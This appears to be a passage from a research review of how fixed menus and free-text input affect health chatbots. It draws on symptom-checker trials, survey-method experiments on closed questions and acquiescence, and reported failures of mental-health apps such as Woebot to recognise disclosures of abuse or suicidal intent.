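Many symptom checkers use fixed questions, so their record gives some idea of how safe the format is. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies of how well people and programs judged the urgency of symptoms. Symptom checkers were right between 11.5% and 90.0% of the time, language models between 57.8% and 76.0%, and laypeople between 47.3% and 62.4%. Symptom checkers ranged from far worse than laypeople to better than any of the language models, so the medical content behind the questions must matter a great deal.

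A randomised trial by the same research group appears to favour the questionnaire. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, asked 600 people in Germany to judge how urgent a case was, showed them advice from either ChatGPT or the symptom checker Ada, and asked again. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's advice but stayed at about 54% with ChatGPT's.

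However, the participants never used either system. The researchers entered the symptoms and showed participants only the results, so the trial compared the systems' advice but did not test how people describe a problem to them. Ada's advantage came from cases that people could treat at home, where its advice raised accuracy from 13.1% to 36.9%, while ChatGPT's lowered it from 16.3% to 8.1%. Recognition of emergencies improved by around 20 percentage points with both systems, though neither change was statistically significant. Ada saved people unnecessary visits to the doctor, but the trial did not show that it kept them safer than ChatGPT did.

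The closest comparison of the two input formats comes from Symptomate. For 28 weeks in 2025, visitors could choose between its questionnaire and a chat in which a language model turned their messages into entries for the same disease program. Marecka and colleagues analysed 116,890 completed sessions. Of the people who started the questionnaire, 73% finished it, typically in under four and a half minutes, while 54% of those who started the chat finished it, typically in more than eight minutes. Chat sessions recorded a median of 36 symptoms and risk factors, compared with 32 for the questionnaire.

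People's answers depended heavily on the questions in each version. A stressful event appeared in 13.3% of chats and 1% of questionnaires, largely because the chat included an open question about recent changes in the person's life. Questionnaire users could mention stress only by listing it as a main complaint. More questionnaire users reported being overweight (27.6%, compared with 11.5% of chat users), possibly because people do not think to mention their weight unless they are asked. Suicidal thoughts appeared at almost the same rate, 2.5% in the questionnaire and 2.3% in the chat.

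The chat could also misinterpret users' messages, a risk that fixed answers avoid. In the company's preliminary internal checks, 73% of what the language model extracted from users' messages was correct. Even so, the chat performed about as well as the questionnaire on 120 test cases. Among users advised to go to an emergency room, 23.7% of chat users said they would, compared with 10.5% of questionnaire users. But these figures come from a voluntary survey that 31.2% of chat users and only 5.9% of questionnaire users completed.

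These results don't show which version was safer, because people chose their own version, the study excluded those who abandoned a session, and no clinician checked whether the advice in individual sessions was right. The researchers also work for the company that makes both versions. The results do show that a questionnaire can be quicker and easier to finish while missing things that an open question would bring out.

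Even a well-designed comparison has to score two kinds of answer fairly, which has proved difficult. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer chatbot, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 64.8% of cases that people could manage at home. The emergency figure came from 64 responses to variations on just four cases. The chatbot had to pick one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department at once), and was told not to ask questions.

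Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, studied how much of this was due to the test. On an asthma case the researchers wrote, three of five models chose the letter for emergency care in at most 24% of trials, but recommended emergency care every time when they could answer freely. The result was the opposite when the researchers ran the original cases through six models. On the four emergencies, the models underestimated the urgency in 17% of answers in the original lettered format and 50% in free text. In all of those free-text failures, the model advised same-day care, which the graders had to count as the less urgent "within 24–48 hours". In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient was asked to check or report, but the patient could not reply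 because the test allowed only one message.

Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom checkers*, argue that written cases are not enough. They want researchers to recruit people in advance, then record the symptoms they develop at home and the care they use. To settle whether menus make chatbots safer, such a study would also have to randomly assign people to buttons or free text, give both groups the same medical advice, and follow up with those who quit before reaching it.

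## How does offering a list change the answers people give?

A closed question comes with a list of answers, and an open question lets people answer in their own words. Survey researchers have compared the two for decades in split-ballot experiments, in which they divide a sample at random and give each group a different version of a question. The groups differ only by chance, so a large gap between their answers must come from the question. The researchers usually ask about opinions and household facts instead of medical problems.

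Kalton and Schuman (1982) explain in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* that an experiment can show that two versions of an opinion question give different results, but usually not which version is better. A researcher can, at least in principle, check what someone says about the number of rooms in their house, but nobody can check an opinion that way.

### Where the unlisted answers go

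After the 2008 US presidential election, pollsters asked people which issue had mattered most to their vote. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes two versions of the question. In the closed version, people heard five issues but could still name a different one.

| Answer | Open question | Closed question |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 35% | 58% |
| One of the other four listed issues, or no answer | 22% | 34% |
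| An issue that was not on the list | 43% | 8% |

The middle row is what remains after subtracting the other two from 100%. Reading out the list cut the share of unlisted answers by 35 percentage points. The economy's share rose by 23 points, and the other 12 presumably went to the remaining four issues, since each was also chosen at least slightly more often when people heard it. Each person heard only one version, so nobody changed their answer. But if the two groups were alike, about four in five of the people who would have named an unlisted issue chose a listed one instead.

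The open version suggests that the list's coverage was no more than 57%, but anyone who judged it by the closed version alone would have put it at about 92%. The designers of the medicine helper could easily make the same mistake. If it had a "something else" button and only eight users in 100 pressed it, they might conclude that their four topics suited everyone else.

The missing 35 points have two possible explanations. Some voters may have settled for a listed issue because theirs wasn't there. Others may have heard "the economy" and realised that it mattered more to them than the first issue they would have thought of. The percentages look the same in both cases, but on a health menu, people who settle for a listed option get the wrong page, while those who recognise a more important concern get a useful reminder.

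A badly chosen list could also produce such a gap. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser studied this in experiments that Kalton and Schuman review. They asked people what they would most prefer in a job. The closed version offered high income, no danger of being fired, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. All but 1% of people chose one of these. In the open version, nearly 60% of answers fit none of the five categories, and many people mentioned pleasant work or good conditions. Accomplishment got 59.1% of the closed answers, while the closest open category got 21.3%. Advancement fell proportionally further, from 17.2% to 1.8%.

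Schuman and Presser then rewrote the list using people's answers to the open version and ran two more experiments. The new list still covered only 58% of open answers.

The list also affected comparisons between groups. In the first experiment's closed version, men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement, but the open version showed no such difference. Survey analysts often assume that the form of a question shifts everyone's answers by about the same amount, so that comparisons between groups remain sound. Kalton and Schuman consider this reasonable in many cases but not all. A company that used the medicine helper's click log to compare the needs of older and younger patients would be making the same assumption.

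Schuman and Scott (1987), in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion*, asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. They offered one group a list of four problems, deliberately chosen because hardly anyone brought them up unprompted: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution. Only 2.4% of people who answered the open question named any of the four, but 60% of those given the list chose one of them, even though they were told they could name a different problem.

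An escape option is therefore a weak substitute for a listed answer. *Revealing the queer-spectrum in STEM through robust demographic data collection* compared two questions about gender in engineering and computer science courses, where students presumably knew the correct answer about themselves. When the form offered male, female and a box for anything else, 0.15% of students gave another identity. With a longer list, 1.13% did. The longer form also let students tick several answers, so the extra options may not explain the whole increase.

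Closed questions can also hide the conditions people attach to their answers. In *U.S. adults' attitudes toward abortion as a (non)essential procedure*, one participant ticked "no" when asked whether abortion was an essential medical procedure, then wrote that it depended on the reason for seeking one. Most people's written answers matched the box they had ticked, but "it depends" was a common theme among those that didn't.

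### Answers from people who have none

People will also choose from a list when they have no opinion. Schuman and Presser asked about two proposed laws so obscure that hardly anyone could have heard of them, and 30% of people gave an opinion. When the question included a "no opinion" option, 10% or fewer did. Other researchers got similar results with a made-up issue.

A stronger version of this remedy is to ask first whether the person has an opinion. In Schuman and Presser's experiments, this typically raised the share of "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 percentage points. Offering a middle position similarly raised the share of neutral answers by 10 to 49 points in two series of experiments.

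Leaving out "don't know" often does little harm to a poll. When Schuman and Presser excluded the "don't know" answers, the remaining opinions usually split about the same way whether or not the question had offered that option. A health program cannot rely on this, because it advises one person at a time. Suppose the medicine helper asks whether a rash appeared before or after the first tablet, and offers only those two answers. A patient who cannot remember will probably pick one, and the program will then treat that guess as part of the patient's history.

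### Labels, order and starting points

Small changes to an option's wording can change people's answers as much as leaving the option out. In January 2002, Pew asked Americans whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy while 34% chose foreign policy. When the second option was "the war on terrorism" instead, 33% chose domestic policy and 52% chose the war. The narrower label reminded people of something they cared about. Similarly, some patients who would pass over a button marked "interactions" might press one marked "alcohol".

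The order of the options seems to matter less. Pew Research Center warns that people tend to choose from the top of a list they read and from the end of one they hear. The older experiments in Kalton and Schuman's review are less consistent. In one set of four simple questions that interviewers read aloud, the first option gained about two points, a result of borderline statistical significance.

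Pew shuffles many of its lists, which spreads the effect of order evenly across the options without removing it. That works for a poll, where only the totals matter. In the medicine helper, shuffling would change which patients press the wrong button, and regular users would have to search for the right one each time.

Much larger differences can appear when a program reaches an answer in steps. Kalton and Schuman describe an experiment by Locander and Burton (1976) on family income. Some people were asked whether they earned more than $5,000, then more than $7,500, and so on up to $25,000, until they said no. Others started at $25,000 and worked down until they said yes. In the first group, 37.5% reported an income of $15,000 or more, compared with 63.7% in the second.

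Although the categories were the same and the question was about a fact, people's answers tended to end up close to the first figure. They may have taken that figure as a hint about what was normal, or stopped early to get the questions over with. A symptom checker that narrows down the severity of pain in steps could have the same problem. It might send more people to hospital if it started with "unbearable" and worked down than if it started with "mild" and worked up. The income experiment is a reason to test both orders before choosing one.

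### What open questions miss

Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* examined 92 open questions from online surveys between 2018 and 2021. On average, about 18% of people skipped them, compared with 1–2% for closed questions. The rate ranged from 3%, when Democrats were asked to name their preferred presidential candidate, to 52%, when people were asked to suggest further ways to reduce inequality between Black and white Americans. The effort needed to answer explained the variation better than the length of the answer or whether the topic was political. The typical skip rate for the most demanding questions was three times that for the easiest.

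Many people who write something in an open field add little. *Application of latent semantic analysis for open-ended responses* examined 163,159 completed questionnaires from a large health study. It found text in the open field of 37.7% of them, but only 17.1% contained a meaningful answer.

People also leave out things they know when they write their own answers. In *Effect of response format for clinical vignettes on reporting quality*, doctors reported which checks they would do before prescribing a TNF blocker, a drug that dampens the immune system and can reactivate tuberculosis. When they wrote their own answers, 65.8% mentioned a tuberculosis skin test. On two closed questionnaires, which offered fixed answers, 85.7% and 95.8% selected it. Some of these doctors probably do the test routinely and forgot to mention it, while others may have ticked it because it looked like the right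 answer.

The closest evidence we have for health chatbots comes from two drug trials. *How experiences become data* (Allen, Mushi and colleagues, 2013) studied patients in South Africa and Tanzania, most of whom had HIV. Staff first asked general questions about the patients' health and medicines, then went through a checklist. The 18 South African patients reported 23 adverse events (health problems during the trial) in response to the general questions and another 20 with the checklist. They also mentioned 17 treatments at first and 23 more with the checklist. The 80 Tanzanian patients gave 285 items of medical history at first and 245 more with the checklist, but added only two treatments to the 196 they had already mentioned.

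Some of the increase may have come from asking twice, because the checklist always came second. Staff also rated all the additional adverse events as mild and unlikely to be due to the drug, and none of the added history or treatments changed whether a patient could take part. Long interviews then found a few more items that both methods had missed. Patients explained that they had forgotten things, thought them irrelevant, been afraid to report them or not known what a medicine was called. A checklist helps patients remember things they had forgotten, but it is much less help to those who are afraid to report them.

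Open answers don't always record opinion more accurately than closed ones. Kalton and Schuman cite indirect evidence that closed questions with well-made lists sometimes classify people more accurately. However, Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, concluded from an experiment that open answers do, on balance, reflect the concerns that matter to people. The wording of an open question also affects what people mention. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, noted that the traditional question about the most important problem "facing this country today" rarely led people to mention global warming. A version that asked about the future of the planet revealed more concern about warming. Similarly, "How can I help with your prescription?" might discourage a patient from mentioning a herbal remedy.

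### Building the list from open answers

Pew's researchers sometimes start with a pilot study that asks open-ended questions, then turn the most common answers into a closed list. This is a sensible first step for a health menu, but Schuman and Presser's rebuilt list shows that a list made this way can still leave out many answers.

A pilot that counts what users type is also a poor way to find rare needs. If one user in 20 has taken too many tablets, a pilot with 100 users has a 99% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). If the problem affects one user in 1,000, the chance falls to about 10%, and the designers would need roughly 3,000 users to raise it to 95%. Even then, they might leave the problem off the list because so few people mentioned it. To find dangerous needs, designers have to consult pharmacists and records of past accidents as well as count what users type.

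### Explaining the options

Even when the right option is on the list, people may read it differently from the person who wrote it. Schober and Conrad tested this in 1997, and *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews* (Schober, Conrad and Fricker, 2004) combined those results with new ones. Professional interviewers telephoned 109 people and asked them 12 questions from US government surveys. The participants answered on behalf of fictional characters, using floor plans, job descriptions and receipts, so the researchers knew the correct answers. Half the cases were straightforward. In the others, participants might have to decide whether a lamp counted as household furniture or whether babysitting for several families counted as more than one job (officially, neither did).

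*Comprehension and engagement in survey interviews with virtual agents* explains that under the strictest survey rules, an interviewer who is asked what a term means can only repeat the question or reply "Whatever it means to you". Under these rules, people almost always answered correctly in straightforward cases, but in only 27% of complicated ones. When interviewers could explain terms in their own words whenever they thought someone needed it, accuracy in the complicated cases rose by almost 60 percentage points, and the median interview length rose from 3.4 minutes to 11.5. Across the five interviewing styles in the study, each extra minute was associated with a gain of about seven points.

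When interviewers were free to explain, people asked for help in only 47% of the complicated cases, and accuracy was higher when interviewers also offered explanations unprompted. People would probably also underuse a help icon next to each of the medicine helper's buttons, because those who misunderstand a word often don't realise it.

Conrad and Schober concluded from a later study that testing and rewording questions could not easily eliminate such misunderstandings either. The study, summarised in Conrad's *Conversational Interviewing*, interviewed a national sample twice about their own homes and purchases. People whose second interview allowed explanations changed their answers more often than people who had two strict interviews, and their reasons fitted the official definitions better. Another study Conrad describes found that answers were less reliable when people hesitated or stumbled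 over their words. An interviewer can notice this and step in, but a button press doesn't show how unsure the person was.

### Chatbots as interviewers

Human interviewers are expensive, so researchers have tried to get some of the same benefits from software. An early comparison, *Tell Me About Yourself* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), collected the views of about 600 gamers on two game trailers. Half filled in a web form and half talked to a chatbot that could ask follow-up questions. The chatbot users gave clearer, more specific and more informative answers.

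In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,800 Americans to a standard survey or one of two versions with a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early language model. In one version, the chatbot mostly asked people to elaborate. Their answers to opinion questions became more specific and better explained, but the extra words mostly repeated themes other people had already mentioned. The average interview took six minutes, twice as long as the standard survey, and people were 2–3 percentage points more likely to drop out after the first question.

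In the other version, the chatbot sorted each open answer into a category and asked the person to confirm it. People confirmed some categories that human coders thought were wrong, partly because people tend to agree when asked. Fewer than 5% chose "none of the above", though the coders gave that label to between 10% and 40% of answers, depending on the question. Starting with free text therefore did not solve the problem of unlisted answers, because people whose answers fit no category often accepted the one the chatbot offered.

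More recent chatbots can hold a whole interview. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) had people in Germany discuss migration with one before answering a standard questionnaire, so the questionnaire could not have suggested what they talked about. Supporters of two parties, the SPD and the FDP, gave fairly similar answers on an 11-point scale about restricting immigration, but social cohesion made up 19% of what SPD supporters discussed in the interviews, compared with 9% for FDP supporters. The scale measured how strict people wanted the rules to be, but not what they were worried about.

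Most participants felt that the conversation captured their views better than the questionnaire, but many would prefer the questionnaire next time, especially those who had to type. Their messages got shorter after about the tenth exchange. All of these people had stayed to the end. The researchers could analyse only 571 of the 1,039 people assigned to an interview, partly because of a record-matching fault and partly because people gave up, most often when they had to speak.

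The interviewer in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) sometimes misheard people, particularly when they used uncommon words. This would be a serious fault in a system that has to recognise the names of medicines. Fatigue is again a problem in *Dynamic Surveys* (2026), because personalised follow-up questions make a survey longer. The paper proposes that software simplify its questions when someone's answers become short or repetitive.

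### From opinions to requests for help

Offering a list probably changes answers less when people want help. A voter who settles for "the economy" loses nothing by it, but a patient who presses the wrong button gets a page that doesn't answer the question, and can then go back. Many patients also arrive with a definite request, such as whether they can drink wine with their tablets. That is more like naming a preferred candidate, which only 3% of people declined to do, than proposing a policy on inequality. An election poll is therefore not enough evidence to assume that the medicine helper misdirects 35 users in every 100.

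But the surveys were also less restrictive than a fixed menu. People in the 2008 poll could name any issue, and most of those whose issue wasn't listed apparently still chose from the list, so the effect could be larger on a menu that allows no other answers.

Research in doctors' surgeries also suggests that open questions and lists both miss things. According to *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, patients bring an average of three concerns to a primary care visit, but an opening question such as "What can I do for you today?" often brings out only one. A list can help with the others. *The person-based development and realist evaluation of a pre-consultation form* describes patients who found it easier to raise low mood and other difficult subjects because a form had asked about them. One woman with lupus suspected that a pain in her side came from her liver,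 but worried about seeming to tell the doctor what to think.

Forms can also distort what patients say when someone else fills them in. In a trial of longer appointments for people with several illnesses, nurses recorded each patient's concerns on a printed agenda. *Can implementation failure or intervention failure explain the result* reports that the nurses often rewrote these concerns in more medical terms, although the agenda was meant to reflect the patient's own view. A language model that sorts free text into a menu's categories could distort what users say in a similar way.

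Asking more questions has its own drawback when the conversation ends in advice. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered two-option questions were more likely to accept faulty plans, but also more likely to accept sound ones (76% compared with 61%). The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any plan that followed, without making them better at telling sound plans from faulty ones.

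If a health chatbot uses both formats, the open question should come first. Pew Research Center finds that people who have just answered closed questions on a topic are much more likely to repeat ideas from those questions in a later open answer. In Allen and colleagues' trial, staff asked general questions before using the checklist. The medicine helper could likewise show an empty text box before its four buttons, so that someone who has taken six tablets by mistake can say so before seeing a button marked "dose".

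## Do people agree because agreeing is the easy option?

When a chatbot offers only "yes" and "no" buttons, people do not treat them equally. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree or say yes regardless of a statement's content. It matters when a chatbot checks a fact ("Have you taken the right number of tablets?") and when it repeats a request back for confirmation, as Bickmore suggested.

Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer (2005), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options*, describe three explanations for why people agree with statements, each with some evidence. Some people are polite by temperament and agree to avoid friction. Others assume that the statement reflects the researcher's opinion and defer to someone who seems to know better. People who want to save effort may also agree because they more naturally look for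 reasons a claim could be true than reasons it could be false. Someone who has not understood the question may say yes for any of these reasons.

Politeness is probably a weaker reason to agree with a machine than with a person. Pew Research Center notes that acquiescence is stronger when an interviewer is present than when people fill in a survey alone. But a health chatbot can still seem like an expert, and pressing "yes" takes less thought than working out whether a statement is true.

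### Two opposite statements about crime

Schuman and Presser measured acquiescence with a pair of opposite statements, in an experiment that Kalton and Schuman summarise. The first was that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and the second was that social conditions are more to blame. They found that 59.6% of the people asked about the first statement agreed, but only 43.2% of those asked about the second disagreed. Both answers express the same view, so the two figures should have been about equal if the wording had no effect.

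A simple model gives a rough idea of how many people were agreeing automatically. Suppose a share *y* of people agree with whatever they hear, and a share *p* of everyone else really blames individuals more. Then

y + (1 − y)p = 0.596 (agree that individuals are more to blame)

(1 − y)p = 0.432 (disagree that social conditions are more to blame)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives y = 0.164, so p = 0.432 / 0.836, or about 0.52. Under this model, roughly one person in six would have agreed with whichever statement they were given, and the rest were almost evenly divided. A pollster who used only the first statement would have reported a clear majority.

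The model assumes that the two groups were alike, that the same share of each agreed automatically, that nobody disagreed automatically, and that everyone else had a definite view and answered accordingly. The last assumption is doubtful, because a person who blames individuals and society equally ought to disagree with both statements. Such people shrink the gap between the two figures, so the model underestimates acquiescence. If they made up 5% of the sample, *y* would be 21.4%, but *p* would still be about 52%.

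Acquiescence distorts the results most when the true answer is rarely yes. In the earlier example, five of every 100 people who open the medicine helper have taken too many tablets. Suppose the helper asks all 100 "Have you taken too many tablets?", and 16.4% say yes automatically while the rest answer correctly. About 21 people will say yes, but only five of them will have taken too many. Asking "Have you taken the right number of tablets?" sounds friendlier and produces few false alarms, but it is more dangerous because about one in six of the people who have overdosed will say yes and carry on. The real rate of automatic yeses is probably lower than 16.4%, since people know more about their own tablets than about the causes of crime.

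### Conspiracy theories and careless answers

Polls can exaggerate belief in conspiracy theories in the same way. In *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, Hill and Roberts (2025) corrected a study they had published in 2023. They had asked people in the United States and China 53 questions about rumours and political facts, each in two opposite versions. For example, some people judged the claim that Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump, and others judged the claim that he did not. Hill and Roberts concluded that acquiescence inflated estimates of false beliefs by up to 50%.

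Some of the largest gaps involved true claims. For example, 64% of respondents accepted the true statement that the director of the FBI had told Congress about new emails just before the 2016 election, but only 22% rejected a statement denying it. Hill and Roberts recommend a correction that amounts to taking the midpoint, here 43%, which assumes that wording shifts answers equally in both directions. For the crime statements, the midpoint is 51.4%, close to the 52% from the simple model. The two methods give different results for rare beliefs. If 16.4% of people agreed with anything and only 5% of the rest held a belief, the simple model would give 5%, while the midpoint would be about 12%.

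The 2023 study also reported that acquiescence was more common among people with strong political views and among the less educated. The education finding was wrong because the survey company had stored the answer "none of the above" to the education question as −3105. In one survey, 14 of the 2,055 people had that value. All other answers fell into eight categories, so those 14 were enough to reverse the result. With the error fixed, more educated people seemed to acquiesce more.

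This contradicted decades of research, so Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) repeated the experiment in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*. They recruited 2,193 people from the original survey platform and 3,036 from a higher-quality panel, where they could check participants' reported education against the company's records.

| | Original survey, corrected | Repeat on the same platform | Repeat on the better panel |
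|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of wording | 14.7 points | 11.7 points | 4.9 points |
| Link with education | More educated people acquiesce more | More educated people acquiesce more | None |

Cruz and colleagues concluded that careless and dishonest participants had created the link with education. Some people on the original platform probably claimed postgraduate degrees they did not have and then paid little attention to the questions. One new question concerned a false story about people eating pets in Springfield, Ohio. On the original platform, the question's wording shifted answers by nearly 25 points among people who reported a postgraduate degree. On the better panel, the wording made no significant difference at any level of education. The pattern on the original platform was weaker but still present among people who passed every attention check.

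In all three surveys, people were more likely to endorse a claim when doing so meant agreeing, so the main finding holds. But the effect was only about a third as large on the better panel as in the original survey. Neither claim about education held up. The link with strong political views remained after Hill and Roberts corrected their data, but the evidence for it still comes from the original survey because the comparison between panels focused on education.

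People who open the medicine helper want an answer and have no payment to collect, so they have less reason to click carelessly than paid survey participants. Some will still press whatever gets them to the next screen. An "I'm not sure" button may not stop them, because on the better panel, wording seemed to have the strongest effect when people could answer "not sure".

### Replacing "agree" with answers that mean something

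A survey can ask people how good their health is, with answers from "excellent" to "poor", instead of asking whether they agree that it is excellent. Saris and colleagues call answers like these construct-specific options, because they name points on the scale the researcher wants to measure. People answering the agree/disagree version have to judge their health and then translate that judgement into agreement or disagreement, while construct-specific options require only the first step.

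It also removes an ambiguity about what "disagree" means. Someone who disagrees with "I am generally a happy person" may be unhappy, neither happy nor unhappy, or so happy that "generally" seems too weak. A "no" to a chatbot's question can be just as unclear. A patient who says no to "Have you taken the right number of tablets?" may have taken six or none, and needs different advice in each case.

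In two surveys of the Dutch public, Saris and colleagues found that construct-specific questions gave more reliable answers, meaning answers with less random error. Statements containing "not" were less reliable than other agree/disagree statements. This may be because "not" makes a statement harder to judge. In an older experiment they cite, people asked to judge statements true or false were wrong about 35% of those containing "not", such as "6 is not an even number", but only 2% of those without it. A chatbot that asked each question with and without "not" to catch automatic agreement would therefore introduce a new source of error. Schuman and Presser avoided this problem by swapping the two causes of crime instead of adding a "not".

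Later comparisons are less encouraging. In *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015), Lelkes and Weiss used two waves of the 2012 American National Election Study to compare agree/disagree and construct-specific questions about political efficacy, people's sense that they can understand and influence politics. The two formats were equally reliable and valid, even among the people most likely to acquiesce. Either the agree/disagree format did little harm, or the construct-specific format did not fix it. The SOM Institute (2023), which runs surveys in Sweden, found slightly better data with construct-specific options but doubted that acquiescence was the reason, because reversing the order of the answers had produced no more inconsistency in the agree/disagree format than in the others.

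Saris and colleagues had anticipated that new answer options could fail as a remedy if people agree mainly when they have no opinion. The new options would not give them an opinion, and they might choose at random.

Acquiescence can still badly distort the relationship between two attitudes when researchers measure both with agree/disagree scales. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) reports 160 tests in which it could do so, and could even make a negative relationship look positive. This can happen because people who agree with everything score high on both scales. For the same reason, a yes-or-no symptom questionnaire might make unrelated complaints appear to occur together.

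Together, these studies give only modest support to the idea that better answer options reduce acquiescence. The stronger reason to use such options in a chatbot is that each answer gives the program definite information.

### Children and people with intellectual disabilities

Many people who find it hard to express themselves also find closed questions difficult, so fixed menus may suit them less well than they seem to. Sigelman and colleagues reported in 1981 that people with intellectual disabilities tended to say yes when in doubt. According to *Questioning the answer*, many researchers then came to regard acquiescence as a trait of the people themselves. Mark Rapley and Charles Antaki challenged this view after analysing interviews in detail. They argued that the results could depend as much on how the interviewer asked a question as on who answered it.

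The two views are easier to reconcile if acquiescence depends on how hard the question is. *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement* cites evidence that people are more likely to give a biased answer when a question takes more mental effort. Questions with negatives, abstract ideas, frequencies or times are particularly hard, so "How often do you miss a dose?" is a poor question for many of these users, even with large answer buttons.

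*Successful interviews with people with intellectual disability* describes conversations with 29 adults in the north of England about sex, risk and daily life. The interviewer used plain questions and 36 picture cards, including one that showed 14 leisure activities. Some people barely noticed the cards, while others worked through them picture by picture. One woman answered "no" when asked if she liked living in her residential home. She didn't explain until the interviewer asked why, and then said that she used to cook for herself and was losing her independence. One man could say that he was not allowed to use the cooker but not why, and according to the study, pressing people like him for reasons can itself produce errors. The pictures were prompts that people could ignore, unlike the options in a strict menu.

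Choosing between named options is not always safer than answering yes or no. *Narrative Practice in Investigative Interviews of Individuals With Intellectual Disability* warns that both types of question can reduce accuracy when people guess or do not fully understand what is being asked. In interviews about crimes, open prompts consistently produce longer and more complete answers.

Very young children tend instead to choose the second of two spoken options. Sumner, DeAngelis and colleagues (2019), in *Cake or broccoli?*, asked 24 children of about two to make choices for a toy bear, such as whether its shirt should be red or yellow, and later repeated each question with the options reversed. The children chose the second option 85.2% of the time when they answered aloud, perhaps because they were repeating the last word they could remember. When they pointed at stickers, they chose it 51.6%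 of the time, about the rate expected by chance. This suggests that visible options are safer than spoken ones, although the comparison is imperfect because the stickers appeared only after a child had failed to answer aloud. In recordings of ordinary conversations with parents, the bias had disappeared by the age of three or four.

In *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions*, preschoolers guessed which of two cups hid a sticker, and a neutral follow-up question from an adult who knew the answer could mislead them into switching. A screen that asks "Are you sure?" might have the same effect on a child who believes the program knows everything.

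### Rewriting the question

Pew Research Center recommends letting people choose between alternative statements instead of asking whether they agree with one. For the medicine helper, suppose the prescription is for two tablets a day.

| | Yes-or-no version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Have you taken the right number of tablets today? | How many tablets have you taken today? |
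| Buttons | Yes; No | None; 1; 2; 3 or more; I'm not sure |

The rewritten question has no answer that just agrees with the program. Patients also do not need to know the correct dose, because the program can compare their answer with the prescription. "3 or more" should lead straight to overdose advice, and "I'm not sure" should lead to a pharmacist's number and help counting the tablets left in the packet. Some people will still press "2" because it looks like the right answer.

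Confirmation questions also need a real alternative to "yes". "You want to know about your dose. Is that right?" encourages someone who has taken six tablets to say yes, much as people in Barari and colleagues' experiment accepted categories that did not fit their answers. Adding "or not?" would probably change little. Kalton and Schuman found that such token alternatives generally make only a small difference to survey answers, while a real alternative often makes a large one. The helper could instead offer "I want to know how many to take" and "I have already taken too many", with a text box below. The second option is meant to change what people think they are being asked, as a new alternative can do in an opinion poll.

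A telephone version needs more care with the order of the options. In *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007) analysed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys and found that, where order mattered, people mostly favoured the second of two options. The effect was strongest when the question or the options were hard to understand. A recorded voice should use short options and read the option that indicates danger last, so that a caller who simply repeats the last option gets an unnecessary warning rather than missing one they need.

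## What happens when someone in danger finds no option that fits?

Designers can add a button for an overdose, but they cannot foresee every emergency. Someone might open a medicine helper because she wants to die, or because her husband has been hiding her tablets. A strict menu gives her no way to say so. The best-known failures come from programs that let people type at some point, probably because a typed message shows what the program missed.

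### When typed text meets a script

Woebot, a mostly menu-driven counselling program, sometimes asked people to type their "automatic thoughts", the negative ideas that cognitive behavioural therapy teaches people to examine. Bickmore reported that when users typed that they intended to kill themselves, Woebot could reply "All of these thoughts are great to work on" and ask them to choose one. Bickmore thought the reply showed ignorance of the danger at best and endorsed the statements at worst.

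*2.3.1 Safety*, part of a longer work on digital mental health care, describes a December 2018 test in which BBC reporter Geoff White posed as a child while using the mental health apps Woebot and Wysa. White typed that he was 12 and that someone was forcing him to have sex. Woebot said it was sorry, but added that the message showed how much he cared about connection, which was "really kind of beautiful". When he typed that he was scared, Woebot suggested rewriting the negative thought to be more balanced. Neither app told him to seek emergency help. Both also missed signs of eating disorders and drug use.

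According to the Irish parenting site HerFamily, Anne Longfield, the Children's Commissioner for England, responded that such apps should recognise child abuse and alert a human. Woebot's makers updated the software and added a check that users were over 18. The age check may keep out children who answer honestly, but it does nothing for an adult who types about an assault. Touchkin, Wysa's maker, also promised an update but defended promoting the app to teenagers. It said it could ensure that Wysa did not increase the risk of self-harm "even when it misclassifies user responses". That is a low standard, because a harmless reply can still leave a child without help.

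The word "misclassifies" suggests that the program failed to match what people typed to the right reply or exercise. People could type anything, but the program could still only choose from a fixed set of responses, which users could no longer see. Someone looking at four buttons can tell that none of them mentions abuse, whereas someone who types a disclosure and gets a warm reply may think the program has understood. Adding a text box to a menu therefore helps only if the program, or a person reading the messages, can act on what people write.

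### Communication boards without the words

Many people who cannot rely on speech use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), which includes picture boards, books and speaking devices. Users who cannot spell depend, for most of their conversations, on a fixed set of words and pictures that other people have chosen. *Reducing the risk of sexual abuse* (Collier, McGhie-Richmond and colleagues, 2006) describes a three-year project with AAC users. Most participants had experienced abuse, including sexual abuse, and had no way of communicating about it.

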